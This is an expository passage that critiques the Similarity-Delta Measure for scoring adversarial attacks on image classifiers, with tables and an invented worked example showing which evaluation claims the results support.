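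A single score would be more convenient than a curve, but it requires deciding how much weight to give success and similarity. *DASH* sets these weights in its training objective, which adds 1.3 times the model's confidence in the correct class to 1.0 times the SSIM shortfall. Lowering the confidence by 0.10 therefore offsets an SSIM loss of 0.13. *DASH* reports that these weights worked well across its datasets. That is a reasonable way to tune an attack, but it doesn't give others a reason to use the same weights.

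Zheng tried to derive the rate from how attacks behave. The result is the Similarity-Delta Measure (SDM), designed for attacks on the latent code of an autoencoder. It starts from two relative losses:

$$\Delta Acc = \frac{Acc_M - Acc}{Acc_M} \qquad\qquad \Delta S = \frac{S_M - S}{S_M}$$

Acc is the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images, and S is the average SSIM between those images and the originals. $Acc_M$ and $S_M$ are the same quantities for plain reconstructions.

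Zheng first considered the simple ratio ΔAcc/ΔS. In the experiments, however, each further loss of accuracy cost more SSIM than the one before. Zheng therefore assumed that accuracy loss grows in proportion to the accuracy still left:

$$\frac{d(\Delta Acc)}{d(\Delta S)} = K(1 - \Delta Acc)$$

An attack that has already destroyed half the accuracy then gains only half as much from a little more distortion as it did at the start. Dividing both sides by (1 − ΔAcc) and integrating from zero gives

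$$-\ln(1 - \Delta Acc) = K\,\Delta S \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{-\ln(1 - \Delta Acc)}{\Delta S}$$

A larger K means that the attack pays less SSIM for the same loss of accuracy. SDM is meant to be this K, with two constants that prevent a logarithm of zero and a division by zero. The paper prints it as

$$\mathrm{SDM} = \frac{\log\left(1 - (1-\gamma)\,\Delta Acc\right)}{\Delta S + \varepsilon}$$

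where ε is 10⁻⁷ and has nothing to do with a pixel limit. The paper reports these scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Victim model | PGD | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 22.48 | 153.8 |
| FocalNet | 14.78 | 149.8 |
| ViT | 21.68 | 225.3 |

The latent attack appears to be about seven to ten times as good, but the formula has several problems.

The printed version has lost the minus sign. Any attack that lowers accuracy makes the logarithm negative, so the score should be negative if the SSIM has dropped too. But all the reported scores are positive, and the paper states that SDM is never negative for a valid attack, so the reported figures are presumably magnitudes.

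The paper also gives two values for γ, 0.001 where it defines the score and 0.999 where it describes the experiments. The experiments almost certainly used 0.001. PGD cut ConvNeXt's accuracy from 83.7% to 1.1%. If PGD's score of 22.48 comes from that run, γ = 0.001 implies an SSIM of about 0.81, which is plausible for a limit of about 10 levels, while γ = 0.999 implies an implausibly high SSIM of 0.99996.

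### Two different starting points

A more serious problem is that SDM uses different baselines, measuring a latent attack's SSIM loss from the plain reconstruction but a pixel attack's from a perfect 1. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Both attacks remove 98% of the victim's accuracy, and γ is 0.001, so the logarithm is −3.86 for both.

| Invented illustration | Latent attack | Pixel attack |
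|---|---|---|
| SSIM with the original | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Baseline SSIM | 0.80 | 1 |
| ΔS | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| SDM, magnitude | 155 | 39 |
| SDM with a baseline of 1 for both | 18 | 39 |

The latent attack scores four times as high although its images are further from the originals. If the loss of similarity is measured from 1 for both attacks, the order reverses. A worse autoencoder could also raise the score. With a baseline similarity of 0.50 and adversarial images at 0.49, ΔS would be 0.02 and the SDM about 193, although the images have lost about half their similarity to the originals.

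As with PSNR, a score measured from the reconstruction can't support a claim about invisibility.

Zheng concedes that comparing the two kinds of attack by SDM is "not fair" because pixel attacks are not designed to maintain high similarity, but still treats the size of the gap as some evidence that the latent attack is better. The illustration shows that the baselines alone could produce such a gap.

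Correcting the baseline would not remove the assumption behind K. If that assumption held, K would stay the same as an attack became stronger, and the score wouldn't depend on the chosen setting. A quick test is to apply the corrected formula to the results of Yang and colleagues, with γ = 0.001 and a baseline of 1. This assumes that ResNet-101 classified all the unaltered photographs correctly, which is nearly true.

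| Pixel limit | MI-FGSM: SDM | DIM: SDM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| 4 levels | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| 8 levels | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 levels | 8.1 | 8.7 |

MI-FGSM's score falls by almost three quarters as its limit rises, and the ranking reverses at a limit of 16 levels. For these pixel attacks, a single SDM score therefore mostly reflects the attack's strength setting. Zheng developed the formula for latent attacks, so it may work better for those.

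Scores for nearly perfect attacks are also sensitive to small changes in results. Increasing accuracy loss from 98% to 100% at the same SSIM would raise the score by 79%, though the change might involve only 16 of 800 images. Zheng reports that SDM is unstable above 99.5% and lists its sudden decay at high attack rates as a problem for future work. The constant γ may contribute to this, because it caps the logarithm's magnitude at 6.9 while ΔS can keep growing.

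### A complete evaluation of two attacks

In this invented example, attack A changes pixels by at most 8 levels, and attack B alters the latent code of an autoencoder. The victim is an ordinary ResNet-50. The evaluator tuned both attacks on other photographs to succeed about 90% of the time, then ran each once on 800 test photographs. The victim had correctly classified both the original of each photograph and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it without an attack. Neither attack optimises any of the scores below.

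SSIM, LPIPS and NIQE cover only the 664 photographs on which both attacks succeeded. The viewing tests use 200 of these, drawn at random, with a different group of 60 people for each combination of test and attack.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | B minus A, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 90.0% (720 of 800) | 91.0% (728 of 800) | 1.0 point (−1.7 to 3.7) |
| People still see the original class | 99% | 94% | −5 points (−8 to −2) |
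| Mean SSIM | 0.93 | 0.79 | −0.14 (−0.15 to −0.13) |
| Mean LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |
| Mean change in NIQE from the original | +0.80 | −0.15 | −0.95 (−1.06 to −0.84) |
| People notice a difference beside the original | 62% | 88% | 26 points (19 to 33) |
| Single images: mean rating of real minus altered | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.80) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | −0.58 (−0.70 to −0.46) |

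The intervals are 95%, except in the last row, where they are 90% to suit an equivalence test. The evaluator chose the test's margin of 0.2 in advance. Participants reported a difference in 6% of pairs that were two copies of the same photograph. The plain reconstructions had a mean SSIM of 0.82 and lowered NIQE by 0.10.

The table supports these sentences:

- "Against this ResNet-50, the two attacks had similar success rates, and the data rule out a difference of more than about four points."
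- "On photographs that both attacks broke, A's images were closer to the originals by SSIM and LPIPS, and people noticed its changes less often."
- "Neither attack was invisible." Even A's changes were noticed ten times as often as differences that didn't exist.
- "When people saw single images, B's passed for unmodified photographs on average, within the chosen margin, and A's did not."
- "Most of B's loss of SSIM came from the autoencoder." The plain reconstructions account for 0.18 of the 0.21.

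It does not support these:

- "B is imperceptible." Its images passed as real on their own, but 88% of viewers saw a difference beside the original.
- "B is the stronger attack." The interval for the difference in ASR includes zero. B also changed what people saw more often. If the 200 images are typical of all successes, valid success is about 89% for A and 86% for B.
- "B improves the photographs." The small drop in NIQE doesn't show that anyone would prefer the altered version, and the autoencoder alone produced most of it.
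- "B is twice as good as A." SDM would suggest this, with scores of about 66 and 33, but only because it measures B from the reconstruction.
- "A stays closer to the originals than B at any success rate." The evaluator tested one setting of each attack, and their curves might cross.
- "Every image from B looks authentic." The equivalence test concerns the average, so some images could still be obvious fakes.
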